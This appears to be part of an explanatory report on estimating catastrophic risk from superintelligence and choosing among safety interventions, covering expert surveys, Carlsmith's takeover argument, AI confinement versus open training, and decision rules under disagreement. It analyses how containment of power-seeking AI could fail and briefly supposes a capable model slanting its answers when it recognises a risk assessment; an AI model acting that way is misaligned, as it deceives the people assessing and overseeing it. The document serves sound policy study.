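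Cost-benefit analysis ranks a different option first than cost-effectiveness analysis does, although both use the same costs. At Jones's $100,000 per person, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to some 340 million Americans. Even the compute limit is then worth hundreds of times its cost. If a government could choose only one option, it should choose safety research, which reduces the risk by 1.4 points more than oversight for only $3 billion more. Oversight would be the better choice only if a percentage point were worth less than about $2.1 billion.

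Other criteria can change the order again. If there is an even chance that superintelligence arrives before the research is finished, the expected cut in risk from research drops from 4.2 to 2.1 points, below both capability control and oversight. If the compute limit also delayed valuable medicines, its cost could be many times $100 billion.

### From a ranking to a plan

A government or foundation can usually pay for several options, but a ranking compares them one at a time. With $10 billion, for instance, it could fund capability control, for an expected cut in risk of 3.6 points. It could instead fund both research and oversight for $7 billion, for an expected cut of 6.4 points if their effects multiply and their chances of adoption are independent.

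The best combination also depends on the target. Suppose the aim is to halve the risk, to 12.7 percent. Research and oversight together would leave it at 17 percent even if people adopted both. Adding capability control would lower it to 12.2 percent, for a total cost of $17 billion. Capability control is therefore part of the cheapest plan that reaches the target, even though it ranks third per dollar. But the chance that people adopt all three is only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 27 percent, so a planner would want a backup.

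Options are substitutes when one makes another less useful. If a very strict compute limit lowered the chance of a superintelligence from 1 to 0.1, safety research would cut the total risk by less than half a percentage point instead of 4.6. Research would become valuable again if the limit collapsed, which is a reason to continue some of it.

Options are complements when one makes another more useful. In the example, capability control makes it harder to teach the AI human values. Research on how to teach values to a confined AI might remove this side effect, lowering the probability of failure from 0.65 back to 0.55. The combined cut would then be 10 points instead of 7.1. The research would achieve nothing unless the AI was confined, so an analyst who assessed it alone would value it at zero.

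Safety rules and safety methods can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose the research produces a method that lowers the probability of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.35, but developers use it only half the time. The average probability is then 0.45, as in the example. A law that raises use to 90 percent would lower the average to 0.37 and cut the total risk by a further 3.7 percentage points. Without the method, the law would have no effect. A funder who ranks the two separately might reject the law before the research has had time to succeed.

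Average returns can also be a poor guide to where to spend the next dollar. In the example, $5 billion of safety research cuts the risk by 4.6 points if adopted, an average of 0.92 points per billion. If each billion achieves half as much as the one before, the first cuts the risk by 2.4 points, the fifth by 0.15, and a sixth would cut it by about 0.07. An option with a lower average return would be a better use of that sixth billion if it cut the risk by more than that. In Jones's main case, too, an additional dollar at the recommended level of spending lowers the risk only a third as much as the first dollar did.

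Some options have the opposite pattern and achieve little until they pass a threshold. A compute treaty, for example, may do little while one major power stays outside it and can build superintelligence alone, then become effective once that country joins. A funder who considered only the effect of the next dollar would never start campaigning for such a treaty, while one who considered only the average effect of a completed treaty might start without enough money to finish. For these options, the useful comparison is between the cost of reaching the threshold and the resulting reduction in risk multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

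## Where do the numbers come from, and how far can they be trusted?

To compare interventions, a decision maker needs to know the baseline risk and how much each intervention would reduce it. Researchers have published many estimates of the overall risk, but few of how a particular intervention would change it. Almost all of these estimates are judgments, because there have been no superintelligence catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

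### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

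AI Impacts collected its next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean had risen to 18.3 percent. About one in ten of the 19,874 invitations received a reply. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled. The answers also predate the containment failures of 2026.

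Such answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the same round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give a 50% chance of every occupation being automated until 2098, even though occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between the two dates in the 2023 round.

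The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent when organisers asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question about extinction. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Estimates from superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and experts in the field differ by roughly a factor of ten.

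Even a perfectly representative survey would not give the baseline risk. When researchers answer "10 percent", they have presumably allowed for some chance that governments and laboratories will act. Suppose a researcher expects an even chance of a safety law that would halve the risk. If *b* is the risk without the law, then

0.5 × *b* + 0.5 × 0.5 × *b* = 10 percent, so *b* ≈ 13 percent

The risk with the law is then a little under 7 percent. An analyst who used 10 percent as the baseline would count part of the law's benefit twice.

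Individuals' public estimates rarely state such conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which makes his figure an estimate of baseline risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent without a date or a condition, so it is unclear how far the two disagree.

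### Why agreement among language models is weak evidence

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question, five times each. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The answers from the researchers in the survey varied five times as much. Loss of control over AI was the cause given in 88 percent of the models' answers.

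This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be, because the models were trained on overlapping text, which probably includes the published surveys, and their developers used similar methods to shape how they respond. In addition, 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk therefore considers the answers unlikely to be independent judgments.

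A standard formula shows how quickly dependence uses up the value of a large sample. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation, since that would require knowing the right answer.

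Two of Kauk's other results are harder to interpret. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0 percent for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2 percent at the highest. More capable models might estimate the danger more accurately, but price is an imperfect measure of capability. Newer models' estimates were also closer to one another than older models' were, which could be because newer models are more accurate or because they share more training data.

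These results matter to risk analysts, who already use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same sort of system whose danger the analysts are assessing. A more capable system might also recognise the assessment and slant its answers.

### Estimates of what an intervention would do

A few studies have asked experts directly about safety measures. In 2023, Schuett and co-authors surveyed experts on AGI safety practices, but collected only ratings, not the reasons for them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts for both ratings and reasons. The experts judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical,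 biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for six of the best-rated measures.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audit before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
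| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Compulsory halt at risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% |

These percentages are the share of experts who thought a measure would reduce risk, not the amount by which they thought it would. If every expert believed that incident reports would remove 1 percent of the danger, and half believed that a compulsory halt would remove 80 percent, incident reports would rank higher. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. This amounts to setting coverage and compliance close to 1 in the earlier model of oversight. Loss of control was not among the four risks, so the ranking may not hold for a superintelligence that its developers never release.

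*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The 272 participants estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. They gave one estimate assuming business as usual and another assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

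| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

The experts thus expected ordinary precautions to remove about half of the risk from misalignment and more than half of the risk from competition. But Saeri and colleagues left the precautions vague, because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have swayed the answers without meaning much even to experts. Each participant may therefore have imagined different policies. The results suggest that experts consider the danger reducible, but do not show whether an audit law would reduce it more than a compute cap.

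The study's catastrophes also differ from the ones this comparison is about, since a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the same year. Estimates are higher with a lower threshold. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050.

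### Forecasts with and without a safeguard

The most useful method comes from research on biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters. They asked the participants to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Then they asked how their estimates would change under precisely described conditions.

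In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimated the risk at 0.3 percent with no conditions. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent, a 68 percent reduction, if governments and companies also adopted two safeguards. The first was to keep advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The second was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar products to screen their customers and orders.

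The same design would work for loss of control. Forecasters could suppose that by 2029 AI systems do nine tenths of a laboratory's research without supervision. They would then estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next five years, first with no further safeguards and then with an outside evaluator who has the power to shut the systems down. These are the two conditional probabilities needed to calculate the evaluator's effect.

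Such questions have to be about how imposing a safeguard would change the risk, not about how high the risk is given that somebody has adopted one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk. In the high-risk world, a safety rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 24 percent, and there is an 80 percent chance that governments adopt it. In the low-risk world, it lowers the risk from 5 to 4 percent, and the chance of adoption is 20 percent. The average risk is then 20 percent when governments adopt the rule and 10 percent when they don't. The rule appears to double the risk, although it cuts the risk by a fifth in both worlds, because governments are more likely to adopt it in the high-risk world.

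The evidence on these forecasters' accuracy is mixed. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. A later trial tested how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted its results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Specialist knowledge therefore does not guarantee a good forecast, even about an experiment that ends within months. Forecasts about superintelligence will probably be worse, since forecasters cannot draw on past cases the way biologists can draw on past epidemics.

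### Carlsmith's argument as a model

Structured models break the overall risk into questions that people may find easier to answer. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the disputed questions and how they connect. The questions include how developers might reach human-level AI, whether self-improvement would be sudden, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, and how safety research would affect each of these.

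The project later turned one argument into a working calculation, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The argument is Joe Carlsmith's, from a report on AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at important tasks. His six conditions for a catastrophe, with 2070 as the usual horizon, are roughly these:

1. It becomes feasible to build such systems.
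2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem useful.
4. People deploy power-seeking systems, which cause enormous damage.
5. Humanity fails to stop them from taking over.
6. The takeover destroys or severely curtails humanity's potential.

Carlsmith's report estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Carlsmith's own probabilities gave a risk of 5 percent. In 2022 the funder Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and supply their own six probabilities. Their median implies a risk of 9.15 percent, but their estimates differed enormously, and some reviewers rejected the division into six conditions.

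The model is built in Analytica, a program for influence diagrams, and anyone can change the six figures with sliders. Users can also give weight to "outside views", which are judgments of an argument based on the record of similar ones. For example, past predictions of disaster have often been wrong. One possible reason is that people warn that "this will happen unless we act", and others read the warning as a prediction that nobody will act. Such a warning describes the baseline risk if nobody acts, so when the disaster doesn't happen, an intervention may have worked.

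*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* lists valuing policies as one purpose of such models, but it does not evaluate any policies. Its model has no decision nodes, so users have to work out for themselves how far to move each slider to represent a licensing law or a better test.

### What uncertainty does to a product

The Analytica model also cleared up a confusion about uncertainty. Reviewers disagree about each of the six figures, so the model lets users replace each figure with a range of possible values. When its builders did this with Carlsmith's estimates, the median result fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent. One writer had taken the same effect as a sign that the risk is lower than people think, but knowing less about a danger shouldn't make it less likely.

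A small example shows what is going on. Suppose all six probabilities are 0.6. Their product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. Now suppose that each is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the others. The average of each is still 0.6. But a factor of 0.3 halves the product, while a factor of 0.9 raises it by only half, so one of each multiplies it by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. In the middle case, with three low factors and three high ones, the product is

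0.3³ × 0.9³ ≈ 2.0 percent

The median has therefore fallen by more than half, but the mean has not changed, because a few combinations have very high products. If all six factors are high, which happens in one case out of 64, the risk is 53 percent.

The general rule for two uncertain factors *x* and *y* is

mean of *xy* = (mean of *x*) × (mean of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*

If the factors are independent, the covariance is zero, so uncertainty does not change the mean of their product. If high values tend to occur together, the covariance is positive and the mean rises. In the example, if the six factors were always all high or all low, the mean risk would be 27 percent instead of 4.7 percent. The Analytica model treats the factors as independent, although its builders doubt that they are.

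Someone who wants a single probability for a decision needs the mean, because it includes the small chance that the risk is very high. For other questions, the median and the low values matter. For example, uncertainty makes it more likely that humanity is alone in the galaxy, because the answer depends on how often a product of uncertain factors is below one civilisation.

The direction of this effect also depends on how the argument is framed. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, but other writers think catastrophe is the default and survival requires six things to go right. Applying the same invented numbers to the second framing gives a 4.7 percent chance of survival. Uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival to 2.0 percent, so the median risk of catastrophe rises from 95.3 to 98.0 percent. The mean again does not change.

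The framings rest on different claims about the world, so we can't use uncertainty to decide which is right. Nate Soares of MIRI expects that many developers will be able to cause the disaster, and therefore that everything has to go right to prevent it. Others reply that humanity has muddled through past dangers without meeting any fixed list of conditions.

The choice of version changes how much an intervention helps, as with the gates in ASI-PATH. In the first version, perfecting one safeguard removes the whole 4.7 percent risk, but in the second it raises the chance of survival only from 4.7 to 7.8 percent. A funder who believes the second version should look for a set of measures that work together, since funding any one alone would achieve little.

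### Newer methods of risk modelling

Since 2025, researchers have tried to bring the methods of other dangerous industries to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a larger range of risks.
2. Divide each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
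4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on capability tests.
5. Ask experts how those indicators would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values at random from each range many times.

The expected damage from cyberattacks is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. If 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 8 percent, the damage rises to $32 million a year. A safeguard that then lowers the rate to 6 percent saves $8 million a year.

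Murray and colleagues also intend the method for loss of control, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The third step would be hard to apply to loss of control, because without AI there is no risk of AI escaping control. Analysts would have to start from weaker AI systems instead, and the incidents of 2026 are only a small, biased sample.

All these steps assume that somebody has thought of the right scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this assumption as the central problem. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts tend to infer future dangers from past ones, so they neglect the other two groups.

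Their remedy is to have one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams repeat this regularly to cover more events that nobody had previously imagined. They base this on an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. With separate teams, the people who invent a vivid story don't also decide how likely it is. The method could cover both misuse and loss of control, but an underwriter's experience with property damage is a poor guide to the probability of an AI takeover.

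Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list what such methods still lack, concentrating on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and including only parts of loss of control. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' steps that different groups can build into their models, but loss of control has no equivalent, so two groups that model it may be describing different events.

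| Source | Danger covered | Estimated effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Misuse and loss of control together | None |
| Uuk and colleagues | Misuse and social harms | Ratings without sizes |
| Saeri and colleagues | Both, as separate risks | One vaguely described package |
| Williams and colleagues | Biological misuse | Two specific safeguards |
| Carlsmith's argument in Analytica | Loss of control | None |
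| Murray and colleagues | Mainly cyber misuse so far | Possible once the quantities are known |

None of these sources estimates how much a specific intervention would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The estimates that exist, such as those Baum and colleagues inferred for ASI-PATH or Gan's for safety compute, come from a few analysts' assumptions.

### Is it better to have no numbers?

Critics of quantification can point to the lack of any track record. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against past floods, but a model of superintelligence risk has no past catastrophes to be checked against, and it is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Even a century without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about which forecasts were right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk this century at 10 percent and another at 1 percent, and both seem equally credible. If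 the century passes safely, the more optimistic forecaster's credibility rises only from 50 to 52 percent.

Precise figures can also make guesses look like measurements. The Analytica model's figure of "9.15 percent" is given to three digits, although the reviewers behind it disagreed about even the first digit. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Adding detail to a model does not necessarily make its results more reliable, because each new quantity and each of its correlations with the others may also be a guess.

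Finally, a model leaves out every pathway its builders did not think of. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds. That makes them unsuitable for certifying a system as safe.

Defenders of quantification reply that decision makers cannot avoid judging probabilities. A government that funds audits instead of confinement has judged audits the better use of its money, whether or not it writes down a number. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Numbers also make mistakes easier to see. If an analyst predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and the damage barely changes, the prediction was clearly wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute.

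Models can also help opponents find out where they disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after analysts introduced a model. AI is a harder case, because superforecasters and AI safety experts still disagreed about the risk after discussing it with each other, even though they agreed on many predictions about future AI. A model might show them which step they disagree on without giving them the evidence to settle the disagreement.

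The defence is strongest when the task is to rank interventions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different totals and still rank two options in the same order. But the models must include the pathways on which the options differ. Suppose every model estimates that confinement lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and a compute limit lowers it by 1, but the limit also lowers the risk by 3 points through a pathway that all the models omit. Every model would then rank confinement first, even though the limit lowers the risk by 4 points in total.

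## How should one choose when the experts' numbers conflict?

Two credible experts can disagree so much that one's figures favour a safety measure and the other's count against it. A decision maker can still choose by one of four rules:

- weight the experts' estimates and take the option with the best average;
- take the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest;
- take an option that does acceptably in most scenarios;
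- wait until research has settled the dispute.

### One choice in two worlds

Suppose a laboratory must choose between strong confinement, which isolates an AI from almost everyone, and open training, in which the AI learns human values from contact with many people. Baum and colleagues inferred the starting values below from Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments. The effects of the two options are invented.

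| World and option | Containment fails | Humans fail to make the goals safe | The AI fails to correct its goals | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, neither option | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.513 |
| Bostrom, strong confinement | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.361 |
| Bostrom, open training | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.585 |
| Goertzel, neither option | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Goertzel, strong confinement | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
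| Goertzel, open training | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.069 |

Confinement interferes with teaching an AI human values. If Bostrom is right, this harm is small, and confinement beats open training by 22.4 percentage points. If Goertzel is right, the harm slightly outweighs the benefit of confinement, and open training comes out ahead by 3.6 points.

### Weighting the experts

Let *w* be the weight on Bostrom's view, meaning the probability that his world is the real one. The expected risks are

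confinement: 0.361 × *w* + 0.105 × (1 − *w*)

open training: 0.585 × *w* + 0.069 × (1 − *w*)

At equal weights, confinement gives a risk of 23.3 percent and open training 32.7 percent. Open training is the better choice only if *w*, the weight on Bostrom's view, is below about 0.14. People can therefore disagree about the weight and still agree on the decision. For example, someone who gives Bostrom's view 20 percent of the weight and someone who gives it 80 percent would both choose confinement.

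The weakness of this rule is that nobody knows the right weights. Barrett and Baum describe testing experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. For superintelligence, the test would have to use questions about present-day AI, and experts who answer those well may not judge superintelligence well.

Barrett and Baum also warn that averaging can hide important differences in the experts' assumptions. In the example, Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view separate weights on the three disputed questions (0.1, 0.3 and 0.9). With those weights, the risk is almost the same under confinement (21.7 percent) and open training (22.4 percent). If all three were replaced with their average of 0.43, confinement would appear less risky by more than 7 percentage points.

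### Minimising the worst regret

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available option would have. A planner who follows minimax regret finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option with the smallest one.

| Option | Regret if Bostrom is right (points) | Regret if Goertzel is right (points) | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong confinement | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
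| Open training | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Neither | 15.2 | 3.1 | 15.2 |

Minimax regret therefore favours confinement, and the planner can apply it without assigning probabilities to the worlds. But the recommendation stays the same however unlikely one of the worlds is. A planner following the rule who was 95 percent sure that Goertzel was right would still confine the AI, at an expected risk of 11.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

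An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose plan A gives a risk of 20 percent in both of two worlds, while plan B gives 10 percent in the first and 28 percent in the second. The largest regret is 10 points for A and 8 for B, so the planner picks B. Now somebody proposes plan C, with a risk of 40 percent in the first world and 15 percent in the second. C has a regret of 30 points in the first world, so the planner rejects it. But C raises B's largest regret to 13 points and leaves A's at 10, so the planner switches from B to A.

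Gan applies minimax regret to a regulator who must set how a laboratory divides its compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. He compares 13 possible "technologies" of safety research, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it also speeds up capabilities, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. The rule must keep customers' losses and delay within the same limits in all 13.

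If customers can use nearly all the compute that becomes free after the takeoff, the regulator should fix safety's share at 14.5 percent and leave capability research at 50 percent. If they can use no more than before, it should set safety at 14 percent and cut capability research to 41 percent. In the ten technologies where safety work does not speed up capabilities, a regulator who does not know how well safety research works does at most 0.15 points worse than the best fixed shares on Gan's grid. The gap is small because a given division causes customers the same losses however well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions are acceptable.

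A regulator's ignorance does more harm when safety work also speeds up capabilities. The laboratory could then do more safety research within the same limits, but a regulator who did not know this would not require it. The largest regret, when customers can use the freed compute, is 5.9 points.

The recommended shares can have a small regret and still leave a large risk. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff, they leave a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, but their regret is zero because none of the other shares that Gan tested within the limits would do better.

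### Doing acceptably in most scenarios

A third approach is to look for an option that rarely fails badly, rather than the best one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when even the experts are sure to be surprised. He favours using several models, learning along the way, and choosing robust options, which work reasonably well across many possible futures.

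*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, explains robust decision making with the board game Othello. A conventional planner predicts the opponent's most likely moves and has to improvise when the opponent plays something else. A robust planner tries simple strategies, such as always turning over the most pieces, in a huge number of simulated games. It then looks for the kinds of position in which the best strategy does badly and prepares a response to each.

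RAND, an American policy research organisation, has used the method on AI, but to study its economic effects. *Managing AI's Economic Future* simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of scenarios. The model distinguishes automation that displaces workers from automation that improves already automated processes.

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used a Delphi study to gather the judgments of 24 experts in the United States on catastrophic harms, including loss of control. A simulation of loss of control would need equations that connect policies to outcomes, and the experts disagree about those connections.

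A planner can reason this way without simulations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its long-term options open. It proposes neither winning the race to advanced AI nor slowing it down.

The rule is weak because its recommendation depends on which risks count as "acceptable" and which scenarios are included. If the laboratory accepts any risk below 40 percent, confinement is acceptable in both worlds and open training only in Goertzel's. If it accepts only risks below 10 percent, confinement is acceptable in neither world and open training is still acceptable in Goertzel's, so the recommendation reverses. An analyst who added ten variants of Goertzel's world would make open training acceptable in most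 scenarios at either threshold. Counting scenarios therefore weights them without requiring anyone to justify the weights.

### What an answer would be worth

The remaining rule is to wait and learn. Its benefit depends on the expected value of perfect information, which Barrett and Baum define as the expected value of a decision made with perfect information minus that of a decision made with only current information. This difference is an upper limit on what research is worth, because no study can do more than remove all uncertainty.

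If the laboratory knew who was right, it would use confinement in Bostrom's world and open training in Goertzel's. At equal weights, its expected risk would be

0.5 × 0.361 + 0.5 × 0.069 = 0.215

Without that knowledge, its best choice is confinement, at 0.233. Perfect information is therefore worth about 1.8 percentage points of risk.

| Weight on Bostrom's view | Best choice now | Value of perfect information (points) |
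|---|---|---|
| 5% | Open training | 1.1 |
| 14% | Either | 3.1 |
| 50% | Confinement | 1.8 |
| 90% | Confinement | 0.4 |

The value is highest at the break-even weight, where current evidence gives no reason to prefer either option. At a weight of 90 percent, the laboratory would probably learn only that confinement was the right choice.

Real research is imperfect, and even an informative study may be worth nothing if it can't change the decision. Suppose a study identifies the correct expert 80 percent of the time, whichever one that is. Starting from equal weights, a finding in Goertzel's favor would still leave 20 percent on Bostrom's view. That is above the break-even weight of 14 percent, so the laboratory would choose confinement whatever the study found. A study that was right 90 percent of the time could change the decision and would be worth about half a point.

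The same reasoning shows which of the three disputed questions to study. Using Baum and colleagues' separate weights, and assuming that the answers are independent of one another, perfect information has these values:

- Whether humans can make the goals safe: 4.8 points. Confinement is the better choice if Bostrom is right about this, and open training if Goertzel is.
- How likely containment is to fail: 0.02 points. Either answer leaves the two options almost equal.
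- Whether the AI would correct its own goals: nothing. The answer changes the risk by the same proportion under both options, so it cannot change which is better.

Murray and colleagues suggest that risk models can guide evaluations by identifying the largest sources of uncertainty and where further evaluation would have the greatest impact. The largest uncertainties may not be the ones where evaluation would help most. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree almost as much about self-correction as about human attempts to make the goals safe, but only their disagreement about human attempts matters for this choice. Research on self-correction could still help a government decide how much to spend on safety in total.

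Gan's results follow the same pattern. If the regulator learned whether safety work speeds up capabilities, its largest regret would fall from 5.9 points to zero. If it learned only whether safety research is unproductive, its largest regret would stay at 5.9.

### Pricing research without pricing the catastrophe

A funder has to compare these percentage points with the cost of a study in dollars, which normally requires a price on the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum recommend a method based on cost-effectiveness that avoids this. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, develops it for global catastrophic risks in general. The most a funder should pay for research is the amount at which the research and the option chosen afterwards together reduce the risk as much per dollar as the best option would have done without research:

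value of the research = expected value of (*c*₀ × *r*₁ ÷ *r*₀ − *c*₁)

Here *c*₀ and *r*₀ are the cost and risk reduction of the option that looks best before the research, and *c*₁ and *r*₁ are those of the option that looks best afterwards. Suppose the first option costs $10 billion and lowers the risk by 4 points, and research would lead the funder to another option that costs the same and lowers the risk by 5 points. The research is then worth 10 × 5 ÷ 4 − 10 = $2.5 billion. If the funder paid that much for the research, it would get 5 points for $12.5 billion in total, the same rate as 4 points for $10 billion.

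Barrett's example compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile of food for everyone on Earth. If the analysis covers only impacts from space, tracking is almost certainly the more cost-effective option, and perfect information is worth $400 million. If the analysis also covers nuclear war, the stockpile does better on average, but tracking still has a 20 percent chance of being the better option. Perfect information is then worth $2 billion, partly because it is more likely to change the choice.

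Barrett calls the example notional, and its dollar figures need particular caution because his derivation replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages, which can differ. If a cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average of 6 ÷ cost is 4, but 6 divided by the average cost is 3. Barrett also allows research to have value when the best option stays the same, whereas the usual definition gives no value to information that cannot change the decision.

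### The price of waiting

If a laboratory uses neither option while it waits for a study, somebody may complete the dangerous system before the results arrive. With the experts' estimates weighted equally, the average risk without either option is 30.7 percent. Even if the study were perfect, waiting would beat immediate confinement only if the chance of the system being completed before the results arrived were below about 20 percent. A less reliable study would justify even less waiting.

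Governments also face the "pacing problem" described in *Radical Optionality*, in which technology advances faster than laws and regulators can adapt. A legislature that waits for clear evidence before drafting a law may finish after the danger has arrived.

The laboratory can avoid much of this loss by confining the AI while the study runs and switching to open training if the results favour Goertzel. Confinement suits the first stage because developers can later give a confined system more contact with people but cannot take back what an open system has learned.

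### Commitments with a trigger

A developer can also decide in advance what evidence would change its plans, for example by promising to stop training if a model fails a specified test. The LessWrong proposal calls this kind of warning sign a signpost and pairs it with a response planners have already prepared. People can then agree on a rule without agreeing on the probability of danger. A follower of Goertzel and a follower of Bostrom may both accept a promise to stop, the first because he expects the model to pass and the second because he expects it to fail.

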